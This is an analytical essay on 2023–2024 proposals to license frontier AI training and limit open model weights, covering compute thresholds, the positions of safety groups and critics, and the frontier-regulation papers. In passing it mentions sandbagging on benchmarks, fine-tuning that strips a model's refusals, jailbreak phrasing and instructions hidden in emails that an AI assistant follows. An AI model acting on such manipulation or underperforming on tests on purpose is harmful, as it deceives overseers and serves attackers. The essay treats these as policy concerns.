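# Proposals to license frontier AI training and restrict open weights, 2023–2024, and the opposition to them

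## Compute thresholds, licences and open model weights

In 2023 and 2024, several organisations worried about catastrophic risk from AI asked governments to license the training of the largest models or restrict their publication. They feared that a capable enough system could help someone build a biological weapon, mount large-scale cyberattacks or escape human control. Most proposals defined the models they covered by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Open-source developers and some academics objected, and the dispute carried over into the laws of 2025 and 2026.

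The proposals mostly concern large language models, which learn to predict text. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT, or it can publish them. Open weights are weights that anyone can download, run and modify, even if the training data and code stay private. Training published weights a little further, which is called fine-tuning, produces a derivative model. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability of its time, though each proposal defines the term differently.

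### Measuring a training run

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the compute used in a training run is measured in total FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) compares this total to the distance a car has travelled.

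Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to learn from the error takes about 4 more.

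Llama 2 70B, which Meta published with open weights in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule matches an example in European Commission guidance, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces. Both give 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

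A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed they actually reach. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, training Llama 2 70B would take about 4,400 chip-weeks. Real runs reach 20 to 60 per cent of peak speed, according to a later study for the European Commission with the same main title (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). At 40 per cent, training the model would take a thousand chips about eleven weeks.

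Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ on average by a factor of 1.4. This difference would rarely matter in a legal test, because most of the thresholds under discussion are at least a factor of ten apart and few models fall close to one. The growth of training runs matters more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published a year after Llama 2, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, some 45 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

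### The case for compute

A regulator who wants to act before a model exists has little evidence to use besides the amount of computation planned for its training. Nobody can test the abilities of an untrained model, but its developer must plan the computation in advance to book the chips and find the money. This is Heim and Koessler's core argument, and it is a strong one. They add that a cloud provider can check a declared total without seeing the developer's code or data, and that a developer cannot evade a threshold simply by computing less, since a smaller run with the same methods gives a weaker model. These arguments rely on scaling laws, regularities that researchers have found between the computation used to train a model and the accuracy of its predictions.

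Compute thresholds also appeal because few organisations can pay for the largest runs, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million and one of 10²⁵ about $7 million, counting only chip rental for the final run and assuming a favourable price. At the same rate, a run the size of Llama 2 70B would cost about $600,000, which a good research grant could cover. Whether a threshold spares small developers therefore depends on where it is set, and a fixed threshold spares fewer of them over time, because the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

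### Compute as a measure of danger

Regulators care about harm, and computation is only indirectly related to it. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and greater capability tends to bring more risk. These relationships are loose, and Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call computation a very crude proxy for risk.

Hooker, who then led the research arm of Cohere, a company that publishes model weights, argues the point much more forcefully in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Better data, training methods and architectures keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to about 77 per cent in two years. Aya 23 8B, which has 8 billion parameters,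 outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

These comparisons are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because Hooker sorts the models by parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much computation as a large one trained on less. By the formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters would match Llama 2 70B's total after 17.5 trillion tokens. Still, few people in the field dispute that a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A threshold that legislators set at the frontier will therefore later have many ordinary models above it and some capable ones below.

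Developers can also make models more capable in ways that a count of training operations largely misses. Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 per cent of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost. The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act (2025) let the developer of the small model leave out the computation used to train the large one. New York's legislators later included distilled models in their own definition (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, *Beyond FLOPs*, 2026). A finished model can also do better by working longer on each question, or by sampling many answers and keeping the best, which adds nothing to the training total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements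 made after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. If so, a model trained with much less computation than the threshold may perform in use like one trained above it.

Some drafters therefore added a test of ability, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to medicine. It has its own defects as a legal trigger. The score isn't known until training is over, so a developer can't use it to determine beforehand whether a run needs permission. A developer can also deliberately lower a model's score on a particular exam without making the model much less capable, a weakness that Heim and Koessler see in benchmarks generally. And a high score for knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine isn't a direct sign that a model is dangerous.

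Erben and colleagues suggest a more modest use of compute thresholds, which is to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models at any time for closer examination, reviewing the number twice a year. This is probably the most defensible version of the idea, but it means no longer claiming that a model above the threshold is dangerous.

### What a threshold can trigger

A threshold only says which models a rule covers. The duties that legislators can attach to it range from paperwork to prohibition.

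| Duty | What the developer must do | Can the government stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Tell the government about a model or a training run | Not under this duty |
| Testing | Check the model for dangerous abilities, and often share the results | Only if another rule attaches consequences to the results |
| Liability | Answer in court for harm, or for a lack of care | Usually only after something has gone wrong |
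| Licensing | Get permission before training, holding or releasing the model | Yes, by refusing permission |
| Ban on release | Keep the weights private | It has already forbidden open release |

"Permitting" is another word for licensing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, is near the top of the table because it required reporting but not permission. Companies using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The rows are ordered only roughly by severity, since a broad liability rule could easily frighten a small developer more than a routinely granted licence.

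Compute is a crude measure of a model's risk, and how much that matters depends on what a threshold requires of developers. A developer whose harmless model crosses a reporting threshold has to file an unnecessary form, but a licence requirement may delay the project by months or end it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on the ground that a duty to register has little downside and gives the government a much better view of the field. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible requirements, and that tests of the model itself should decide anything more serious. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute thresholds as a direct basis for high-stakes decisions about acceptable risk. Even researchers who supported compute thresholds therefore gave reasons against basing a licence on FLOP alone. A licensing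 scheme could meet their objection by using FLOP only to decide who must apply, and judging each application on evidence about the model.

A government that introduces reporting rules creates a legal definition, an office and a list of who owns the large computers, all of which would also serve for licensing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which describes significant potential in governing AI through compute, warns that the same tools, pushed to extremes, could threaten privacy, infringe civil liberties and concentrate power. Someone who expects reporting rules to expand in this way has a reason to oppose even a light reporting requirement.

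### Duties that continue after release

Open weights raise a separate difficulty, even under rules that never mention them. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) gives the clearest account of it. Howard, who co-wrote an influential early paper on fine-tuning language models, was arguing against a California bill, SB 1047, but the technical part of his account does not depend on his politics.

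He distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving others its weights and code, from deploying it, which means running it as part of a working system such as a chatbot. When a company deploys a model and keeps the weights, every user's questions pass through machines it controls, so it can keep records, refuse requests, close accounts, fix faults quickly or shut the system down.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can download them and run the model on their own or rented computers. Their requests do not reach the developer, so it cannot monitor use. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can make a provider recall a model from the market, but a developer cannot recall published weights, because existing copies would keep working even if it took down the download page. The developer also cannot meet a duty to be able to shut the model down, because it can switch off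 only its own machines.

The developer also cannot lock in the model's behaviour before release. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave Beijing's official answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang. Other developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and the resulting model called Taiwan a sovereign state and described the mass detention of Uyghurs. The same procedure can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. Holding the original developer responsible for derivative models would therefore make it responsible for changes it can neither see nor prevent.

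A rule can effectively prohibit the open release of model weights without mentioning it. For example, a statute might require the developer of any model above a compute threshold to monitor misuse and to be able to withdraw the model from every user on request. A company that keeps its weights private could comply, at some expense, but one that publishes them would break the law on the day of release, regardless of what the model can do.

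Howard goes further and argues that a duty to show that a model is safe before release has the same effect, since anybody can turn a general-purpose model to any purpose. His argument holds only if the law requires a guarantee against all harm. If the law instead requires developers to show that a model doesn't give serious help with a short list of catastrophic acts, they can fine-tune it for those acts, as an attacker would, and measure the results. A weak model will pass, though it is harder to predict what attackers will manage two years later. Drafters can also remove the conflict over a shutdown duty by limiting it to copies that the developer still controls. Howard proposes regulating deployment instead of release, which protects open developers completely but relies on the person running the model to obey the law.

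Supporters of restriction can accept nearly all of the technical account and still reach the opposite conclusion. If a model might help someone kill a great many people, they can argue, the best reason not to publish it is that nobody can ever recall it. Better drafting cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ about how dangerous the next models will be.

### The parties in 2023, and the question about them

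The safety groups, among them the Center for AI Policy, founded in Washington in 2023, had the main policy aim of reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Pistillo and colleagues also list OpenAI and Microsoft among the early supporters of compute thresholds. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold of capability or computing resources as a starting point for governing superintelligence, and a few days later Microsoft suggested that compute might be the best criterion then available. Large laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept the weights of their strongest models private, so restrictions on release would affect them little. Howard suggests that such restrictions would help them.

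Among the opponents, Meta and the Paris start-up Mistral AI had money at stake because they published weights as part of a business strategy. Most volunteer developers had no financial stake. Some belonged to groups such as EleutherAI, which began on a chat server in 2020 and trained its own open models, while many more fine-tuned other people's models at home. Academics were divided. Gillian Hadfield and co-authors called in July 2023 for a national registry of large models, while other academics relied on open weights for their research because studying a model's internal workings requires access to its weights.

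One explanation for the lasting opposition to AI safety policy is that safety groups provoked it by asking for licences and limits on open weights. On this view, the developers and academics who became opponents could have accepted a reporting rule, and Executive Order 14110 provoked them much less. There are at least three rival explanations. Companies may have been protecting their revenue. Developers may have distrusted the large laboratories and seen any threshold those laboratories endorsed as an attempt to shut out competition. Or it may be that opponents believed in open software, or did not believe in catastrophic risk, long before anyone proposed a licence.

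Testing this requires separating critics of a particular bill from committed opponents, meaning people or bodies that keep opposing frontier safety rules after legislators have resolved the specific objection they raised. For example, a developer who attacks a shutdown duty but stops objecting once it covers only the developer's own machines was criticising one clause. If the developer then attacks the reporting requirement in the same bill, it looks like a committed opponent, although it may honestly have had two objections and raised the larger one first.

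Calling someone a committed opponent describes their conduct and leaves the cause open. To show that the licensing proposals were the cause, we would need signs that the person was open to some regulation before 2023 and changed afterwards, and preferably that they gave the proposals as the reason. Someone who was already denouncing all software regulation in 2022 may well be a committed opponent, but the proposals cannot be the cause.

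## The GPT-3-scale thresholds that safety groups proposed in 2023

On 13 April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and the internet, asked the public how to make AI developers accountable. The resulting report, NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), describes 34 questions, focused particularly on audits, assessments and certifications. NTIA had no power to license AI models, but it could recommend policy to the rest of the government. It received more than 1,400 responses, including one from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that had just persuaded the heads of several leading laboratories to sign a one-sentence warning about extinction. The centre supported licensing and suggested a threshold low enough to cover open models already in use.

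### The Center for AI Safety's comment

The centre's comment, from June 2023, defined a class of "powerful AI systems". The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn quoted the definition in an essay of January 2024. A system would belong to the class if it met any one of three tests:

- training it took at least a set amount of computation, such as 10²³ FLOP;
- it had a large number of parameters, such as 80 billion;
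- it did well on a benchmark, for instance by scoring above 70 per cent on MMLU.

The centre offered all three figures as examples. It described 10²³ FLOP as roughly what OpenAI had needed to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so by the usual formula it took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about three times the suggested threshold. The centre also wanted to update the threshold as algorithms improved, which, as 1a3orn pointed out, means lowering it.

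A model had to meet only one of the tests, so a developer could not avoid the definition just by keeping the parameter count low. Llama 2 70B has fewer than 80 billion parameters, but Meta trained it with about eight times the threshold amount of compute. The MMLU test could also have covered people who had never trained a large model. Some fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 70 per cent, so under a literal reading of the definition, a volunteer who did a little extra training at home could have become the developer of a powerful AI system.

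1a3orn judged that the requirements attached to this definition would effectively ban publishing any covered model's weights. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12*, which summarised the consultation, gives a fair idea of the regime the centre favoured. It describes what licences could require in general, though, and not the terms of the comment. Before training a frontier model, a company might have to strengthen its information security so that adversaries could not steal the model. It might also have to deploy the model gradually, plan how to respond to incidents, and review potentially dangerous research internally before publishing it. After training, the company might have to demonstrate that the model was safe, much as a drug company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling a drug.

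None of these duties mentions open weights, and whether they rule out publishing them depends mostly on how long the duties last. A company that must protect the weights from theft only until an agency approves the model can publish them afterwards, but if the duty lasts as long as the model is in use, publication is a breach because it gives everyone the weights. A duty to deploy gradually can allow publication in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, starting with the smallest version. An incident plan is little use for copies that the developer does not run. 1a3orn's verdict is therefore right for duties that continue after release. A sympathetic agency could have read the same list more narrowly, but a developer could not have known in advance whether its agency would do so.

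### What the centre told open-source developers

The centre told its newsletter readers that licensing would probably not affect start-ups or open-source developers, because current proposals covered only a handful of frontier systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. It did not mention its own figure of 10²³ FLOP, which is inconsistent with this reassurance.

PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 25 times the suggested threshold, and GPT-4 took more. The same newsletter mentioned that a team in Abu Dhabi had built the world's best open-source language model. That model, Falcon 40B, had 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice the threshold. BLOOM, which an international group of researchers published in 2022, exceeded both the compute and parameter thresholds. A start-up could also easily have afforded a training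 run of 10²³ FLOP, which costs about $70,000 at the favourable rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024.

Probably nobody at the centre had compared the number with the models then available. Publishing the figure in a public comment would have been odd if the centre had meant to cover Falcon and hide the fact. A compute threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, without the other two tests, would have exempted Falcon 40B, BLOOM and Llama 2 and still covered both models the centre named. This tenfold increase would have resolved much of 1a3orn's later complaint, at least for the models of mid-2023.

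1a3orn also quotes the centre's claim that its proposals would regulate only a small fraction of AI development. This may well have been true, since few organisations trained models above 10²³ FLOP. But most people who work with AI adapt models that others have trained, so limiting a few releases could affect many people. A licensing agency that stopped Meta from publishing Llama 2 would also have prevented the thousands of models fine-tuned from it, without regulating their makers.

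Meta published Llama 2 the following month, and the Center for AI Safety responded mildly. In *AI Safety Newsletter #15*, it said it expected the model to be valuable to safety researchers but thought malicious use equally likely. It accused Meta of either ignoring the potential for misuse or gambling that some misuse now would help safety later. It did not say that the government should have stopped the release, which suggests that it was not campaigning to abolish open weights.

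### Higher thresholds in the same consultation

Others proposed higher thresholds than the centre's at the same time. Hammond (2023), in *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, proposed setting one at the computing power needed to match GPT-4 across a range of benchmarks. Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological development, and he expected powerful general AI fairly soon. Companies above his threshold would have to disclose their plans to train a model and let outside auditors check the model's alignment and the company's security. He wanted the government to limit any licensing to the most powerful systems, especially those not yet built.

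Hammond's reasons count against a GPT-3-scale rule even for someone who shares the centre's fears. He thought that the frontier models of the day, including GPT-4, posed demonstrably limited risk to human life, and that existing law could handle the harm they did. He also worried that burdens on existing models would shift investment from deploying them to building larger ones, which could bring the dangerous systems sooner and leave less time to prepare for them.

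Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) also asked for less direct controls than a licence, namely better evaluations of models and a framework for auditing them.

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned memo apparently from 2023, since it refers to NTIA's request as recent, proposed a more drastic scheme. It would have required three licences: one to gather more than about 1,000 specialised chips, one to run a very large training job, and one to give others access to the finished model. Publishing the weights would carry stricter requirements than offering a chatbot. The training licence would apply above 10²⁷ "bit operations", which the author placed just beyond the current frontier, so no developer of open models would have needed one yet. If a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, as it does in US export rules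 for chips, this is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 600 times the centre's figure. The release licence could have covered existing models, since the author suggested model size as a simple trigger and mentioned that a few dozen models already had more than 100 billion parameters. The author also asked for criminal penalties and conceded that controls on open-source software are rare.

### The Future Society, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute

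The Future Society, a think tank that advises policymakers in Europe and the United States, went further than the Center for AI Safety in one respect. Its report *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* divided general-purpose models into types. As 1a3orn describes it, Type 2 covered models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or scoring between 68 and 88 per cent on MMLU. Under the heading "Absolute Trustworthiness", the report said that providers of these models would have to monitor each model's abilities and behaviour continuously and be able to roll back or shut down models they had already deployed.

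A developer who publishes weights can't do either of these things, for the reasons Howard gives, however harmless the model is. The duties themselves therefore ban open release, even without a strict reading. The Future Society also seems to have disliked open release as such. It called Meta's handling of the first Llama model a particularly egregious case of misuse. It also criticised the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence, describing as abusive the clause in which developers decline to guarantee that their software is fit for any purpose. Nearly every open-source licence has such a clause, because volunteers would otherwise risk being sued over work they gave away. Even an open-source developer with no interest in language models could reasonably take that criticism as an attack on ordinary practice.

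PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023 to stop the development of more powerful AI, proposed the lowest threshold. It wanted developers to get approval for training runs above a certain size and gave one billion parameters, only as an example. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion. Training a one-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which costs less than $10,000 at Heim and Koessler's price. The licence was for training and applied equally to open and closed models. In practice, individual researchers and hobbyists would have needed the same approval as Google. Such a low figure is easier to understand from a group that wanted much less AI development altogether.

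The Future of Life Institute, known for its March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, did not include a numerical threshold in its request for licensing. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a letter to congressional leaders written shortly before the British AI summit that November, the institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice supported a tiered federal licensing regime. It was modelled on the framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had published in September. Licences would cover general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

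The letter never mentions open weights, but its test for a licence would be very hard for an open developer to pass. The two organisations wanted the regulator to refuse deployment of an advanced system unless its developer could show that it was ethical, fair, safe and reliable, and that its benefits outweighed its risks. An open developer can't show that every later version will be fair and reliable in the hands of strangers. If "deployment" includes publishing weights, the test comes close to requiring the guarantee against all harm that Howard warned about. If it means only running a public service, the test doesn't cover the release of weights. The two organisations probably had chatbots in mind and did not consider open release.

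They also compared the new regulator to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which is a strange choice for a licensing scheme because American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the agency steps in later with tests and recalls. A regime like that would have been much lighter than the one in the letter.

### 1a3orn's list

1a3orn's January 2024 essay argued that many safety organisations and individuals had advocated bans that would have "criminalized" the open release of models that already existed, and that still more had tried to hold open models at about their ability at the time. 1a3orn wrote it to rebut supporters of AI safety who were telling open-source users that almost nobody wanted to ban the models they had, and that the proposals concerned a tiny number of future systems.

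The list behind this claim mixes formal proposals with casual remarks, and they deserve different weight.

| Whose position | Kind of statement | Effect on open release |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Comment to a federal agency | Implied ban, if the duties continue after release |
| The Future Society | Policy report | Implied ban, through the duties to monitor and retract |
| Center for AI Policy | Interview about a planned bill | Explicit ban above 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP or 85 per cent on MMLU |
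| PauseAI | Campaign proposal | Approval needed for training; no separate rule on release |
| StopAI | Campaign aim | Ban on all models above 10²³ FLOP, open or closed |
| Jeffrey Ladish | One person's remark | Asked the government to prevent the release of Llama 2 |
| Head of SaferAI | One person's remark | Accepted open release up to about the level of the first Llama |

Ladish runs a non-profit that demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, and SaferAI is a small research and advocacy group. StopAI was a campaign that the London company Conjecture advised. 1a3orn also mentions people who want developers to be liable for any damage their open models cause, but names none of them and cites no text.

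The central factual claim is correct. Several organisations proposed training-compute thresholds below the amount used for open models that people were running in January 2024, and at least two of these organisations attached requirements that the models' developers could hardly have met.

Other parts of the essay are overstated. None of the passages that 1a3orn quotes from these organisations mentions criminal penalties, so "criminalized" is an inference about how a government would enforce the rules. Only the Center for AI Policy and StopAI propose an outright prohibition in the essay, and StopAI's applied equally to GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy had by then raised its threshold well above Llama 2, which suggests that some of the drafters were willing to listen. A rule about new releases would also have left existing copies on people's computers. The groups' proposals could have prevented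 the publication of Llama 2, and everything that developers later built on it, if governments had adopted them in time.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, interprets the same record differently. The blog has many readers in the AI safety movement, and the writer is neutral on open weights. He says that most safety organisations have quietly stayed neutral too, and that none he knows of has made the issue a centrepiece. A few have proposed policies that happen to be incompatible with open weights, he writes, but they present this as collateral damage. He admits that he does not follow the whole field closely.

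The "collateral damage" explanation fits the Center for AI Safety well, and also the Future of Life Institute, which has no entry on 1a3orn's list. It fits The Future Society and Ladish badly, since both objected directly to Meta's releases, and so did PauseAI, which accused Meta of reckless irresponsibility over Llama 2. Few of the people harmed will find the explanation comforting. Whether a group set out to stop open release still affects what happens next, because a group that didn't can raise its threshold or narrow a duty without giving up much of what it wants, while a group that thinks publishing Llama 2 was reckless can concede much less.

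1a3orn's own reaction is some evidence that the proposals provoked the opposition. The essay argues that open models have become increasingly vital to AI safety research, and cites the proposals as the reason for treating their sponsors as an "anti-open source" movement. It urges open-source developers to organise politically before the other side wins, and ends by comparing parts of the AI safety movement with the environmentalists who helped to block nuclear power. This shift from specific grievance to general hostility is roughly what the provocation theory predicts. But one pseudonymous writer can't establish the theory, and the essay doesn't describe 1a3orn's views on regulation before 2023.

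According to 1a3orn, safety groups had mostly addressed these documents to officials and legislative staff and made little effort to tell the public. If so, most open-source developers could not have reacted to the proposals in the summer of 2023. They would have learned of them months later from critics, who naturally picked out the lowest thresholds and the harshest requirements.

### Feasibility and effectiveness

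In June 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that licensing is neither a feasible nor an effective way to deal with AI risks. Licensing is infeasible if the government can't stop unlicensed people from training or spreading the models, and ineffective if the harm happens anyway or the licences do as much harm as they prevent. The two claims need different premises, and the answers to both depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

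The objection that licensing is infeasible because training is too cheap and widespread to police is wrong at the frontier, but it applies at the Center for AI Safety's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Hammond expected the next doubling of performance to raise the total cost of training 10 to 100 times, which would leave only a few companies able to compete. The memo on licence requirements adds that the government can find large runs by tracking specialised chips, because each run needs thousands of them and few companies make them. But a hundred A100 chips working at 40 per cent of their peak speed would finish a 10²³ FLOP run in about thirteen weeks, and the memo's proposed hardware licence would start at ten times that many chips. To enforce the Center's threshold, an agency would have to watch computers of a size that many universities own.

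Another premise is that models spread uncontrollably once published, which supporters of licensing mostly concede. The memo calls a licence requirement for modified models "unenforceable practically", because individuals can make them with little computation and upload them anonymously. Hammond likewise considered open-source models intrinsically resistant to regulation. The memo therefore proposes controlling the training and the first publication, since both usually involve an identifiable developer with something to lose. This is reasonable within one country, but abroad it depends on persuading other governments to cooperate. 1a3orn notes that a US rule might have done nothing about Falcon 180B, a larger successor to Falcon 40B, because the developer was in the United Arab Emirates. The memo envisions using American control over chip exports as leverage, which might work on a country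 that needs the chips but does nothing about weights already on the internet.

Critics who call licensing ineffective often begin by observing that criminals don't apply for licences. That argument is weak on its own, because a licence is supposed to bind the law-abiding company whose model the criminal would otherwise download, and hardly any criminals could train a frontier model themselves. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes a stronger version of the argument. It argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, people who want access badly enough will train their own models or obtain existing ones by theft, bribery or blackmail, so restriction would leave the technology with the very rich and the unscrupulous. Supporters can reply that stealing a well-guarded model is much harder than downloading a free one, which is why both the Center for AI Safety and the memo include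 security among the conditions for a licence. Such security reduces the number of dangerous users but not to zero, and whether that is enough depends on whether the harm in question takes one attacker or many.

The most serious premise, set out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, is that groups with exclusive access to very capable models could become stronger than any state, and that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjection. The Center for AI Safety thought the same licences could relieve the pressure on companies to race ahead and cut corners. Its best reply on concentration is that the cost of training already limits the frontier to a few firms, so a licence only adds government supervision to a concentration that exists anyway. That reply is strong for a model costing $100 million but fails for one costing $70,000, because many organisations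 could afford to train such a model and the licence would keep them out.

Opponents of licensing also need an alternative, and they usually propose better defence at the point where an attack happens. Hammond expected society to handle convincing fakes and spam from open models with verification systems that improve as the attackers do. This is a good plan for frequent, individually small harms because defenders get many chances to learn, but the first failure against an engineered pathogen could kill a great many people. However, nobody had shown in 2023 that a model of GPT-3's size could help much with a pathogen, so this risk is a weak argument for a threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

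## Two 2023 research papers on frontier regulation and open release

Researchers made the most detailed case for regulating frontier models in 2023. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that governments would have to supervise the most capable models from training onwards, and listed licences among the possible tools. Jeremy Howard responded the same month in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. In the autumn, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) addressed the narrower question of when a developer should decline to publish a model's weights. The two papers share three authors, and neither proposes a licence for the open models available at the time.

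### The people behind the frontier paper

*Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, including Markus Anderljung, then head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research group in Oxford. Three of the six lead authors worked at large laboratories: Joslyn Barnhart at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI. The other eighteen authors included more staff from both companies, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Yonadav Shavit, who contributed as an OpenAI contractor. Hooker, who criticized compute thresholds a year later, and Hadfield, who wanted a national registry, were also authors. Anderljung and colleagues state on the first page that being listed as an author does not mean that a person or their employer endorses every claim.

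Howard correctly pointed out that many of the paper's 24 authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. None listed Meta, Hugging Face or EleutherAI as an employer. A developer who already suspected the large laboratories of wanting to shut out competitors would have seen these affiliations as a sign of such a plan, but they are weak evidence of one, since 15 of the 24 listed no tie to an AI company.

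### Why frontier models are hard to regulate

Anderljung and colleagues defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think any model then in use had such abilities, but considered it prudent to assume the next generation might. They named three problems that make these models harder to regulate than other software.

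The Unexpected Capabilities Problem is that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training grows, but its skill at a particular task, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, can jump suddenly. Users also discover abilities after release. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers considerably without any change to the weights. Sceptics had argued that the jumps are an artefact of measurement, because a test that accepts only exact answers gives no credit for getting closer. *Frontier AI Regulation* responds that exact success is often what matters, and that nobody knows beforehand which more lenient measure would have predicted it. This is a good reply for a regulator, who can't judge a model that doesn't exist yet from a smooth curve that researchers can draw only afterwards.

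The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers can't reliably stop a deployed model from doing harm. Users find ways to phrase requests that get around its refusals, and an attacker can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will follow. Whether a request is harmful may also depend on circumstances the developer never sees.

The Proliferation Problem concerns how fast AI abilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running a finished one costs very little, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. Models spread through publication, theft and imitation. Users posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on several websites within a week of Meta offering it to researchers.

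Together, these problems are an argument for acting before release. If a developer may not know what its model can do, can't control the users and can't get the model back, a rule that takes effect after the first harm may come too late, especially if that harm is an engineered pandemic.

### Standards, information and compliance

The proposed regime has three parts. Governments would organise a process for writing safety standards with developers, academics and consumer representatives. They would obtain information through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protections. They would ensure compliance through voluntary certification, an agency that can fine developers, or licences.

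Anderljung and colleagues support some of these measures much more confidently than others. They want work on standards to start at once and think governments could consider better reporting immediately. They expect self-regulation to be insufficient and think government will therefore have to enforce the standards in some way. They consider licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They write that requiring licenses for present-day systems could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

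They do describe what licensing would involve if that point came. A developer would need permission to deploy a frontier model widely and might also need permission to train one, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use unreleased models internally. A training licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each run. One precedent they cite is the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires most people who hold them to register, undergo security checks and accept inspections. They suggest subsidising the cost for smaller organisations.

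Licensing also requires a test that applicants can pass or fail, and no good one existed in 2023. Thornton, Schuett and colleagues told the NTIA in June 2023, in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, that the field had no established criteria for evaluating such models and only a few people able to audit them. Anderljung was also among the response's four authors. An agency that began licensing that summer would have had to decide largely by intuition, which is a better argument for delay than a general dislike of regulation.

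The paper ends more urgently, with the statement that uncertainty about the best approach "should not impede immediate action". Given the paper's conditions for licensing, that action seems to mean building up standards and expertise. But a worried developer who read only the summary and conclusion could easily have taken it as a call for the whole regime.

### Consequences for open models

Anderljung and colleagues call open release a potentially important public good. To spare small and academic developers, they suggest that regulators might at first exempt every model trained with less than about 10²⁶ FLOP. This threshold is a thousand times the Center for AI Safety's figure and about 120 times the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. It would therefore be unfair to say that they wanted to license the open models people were using in 2023.

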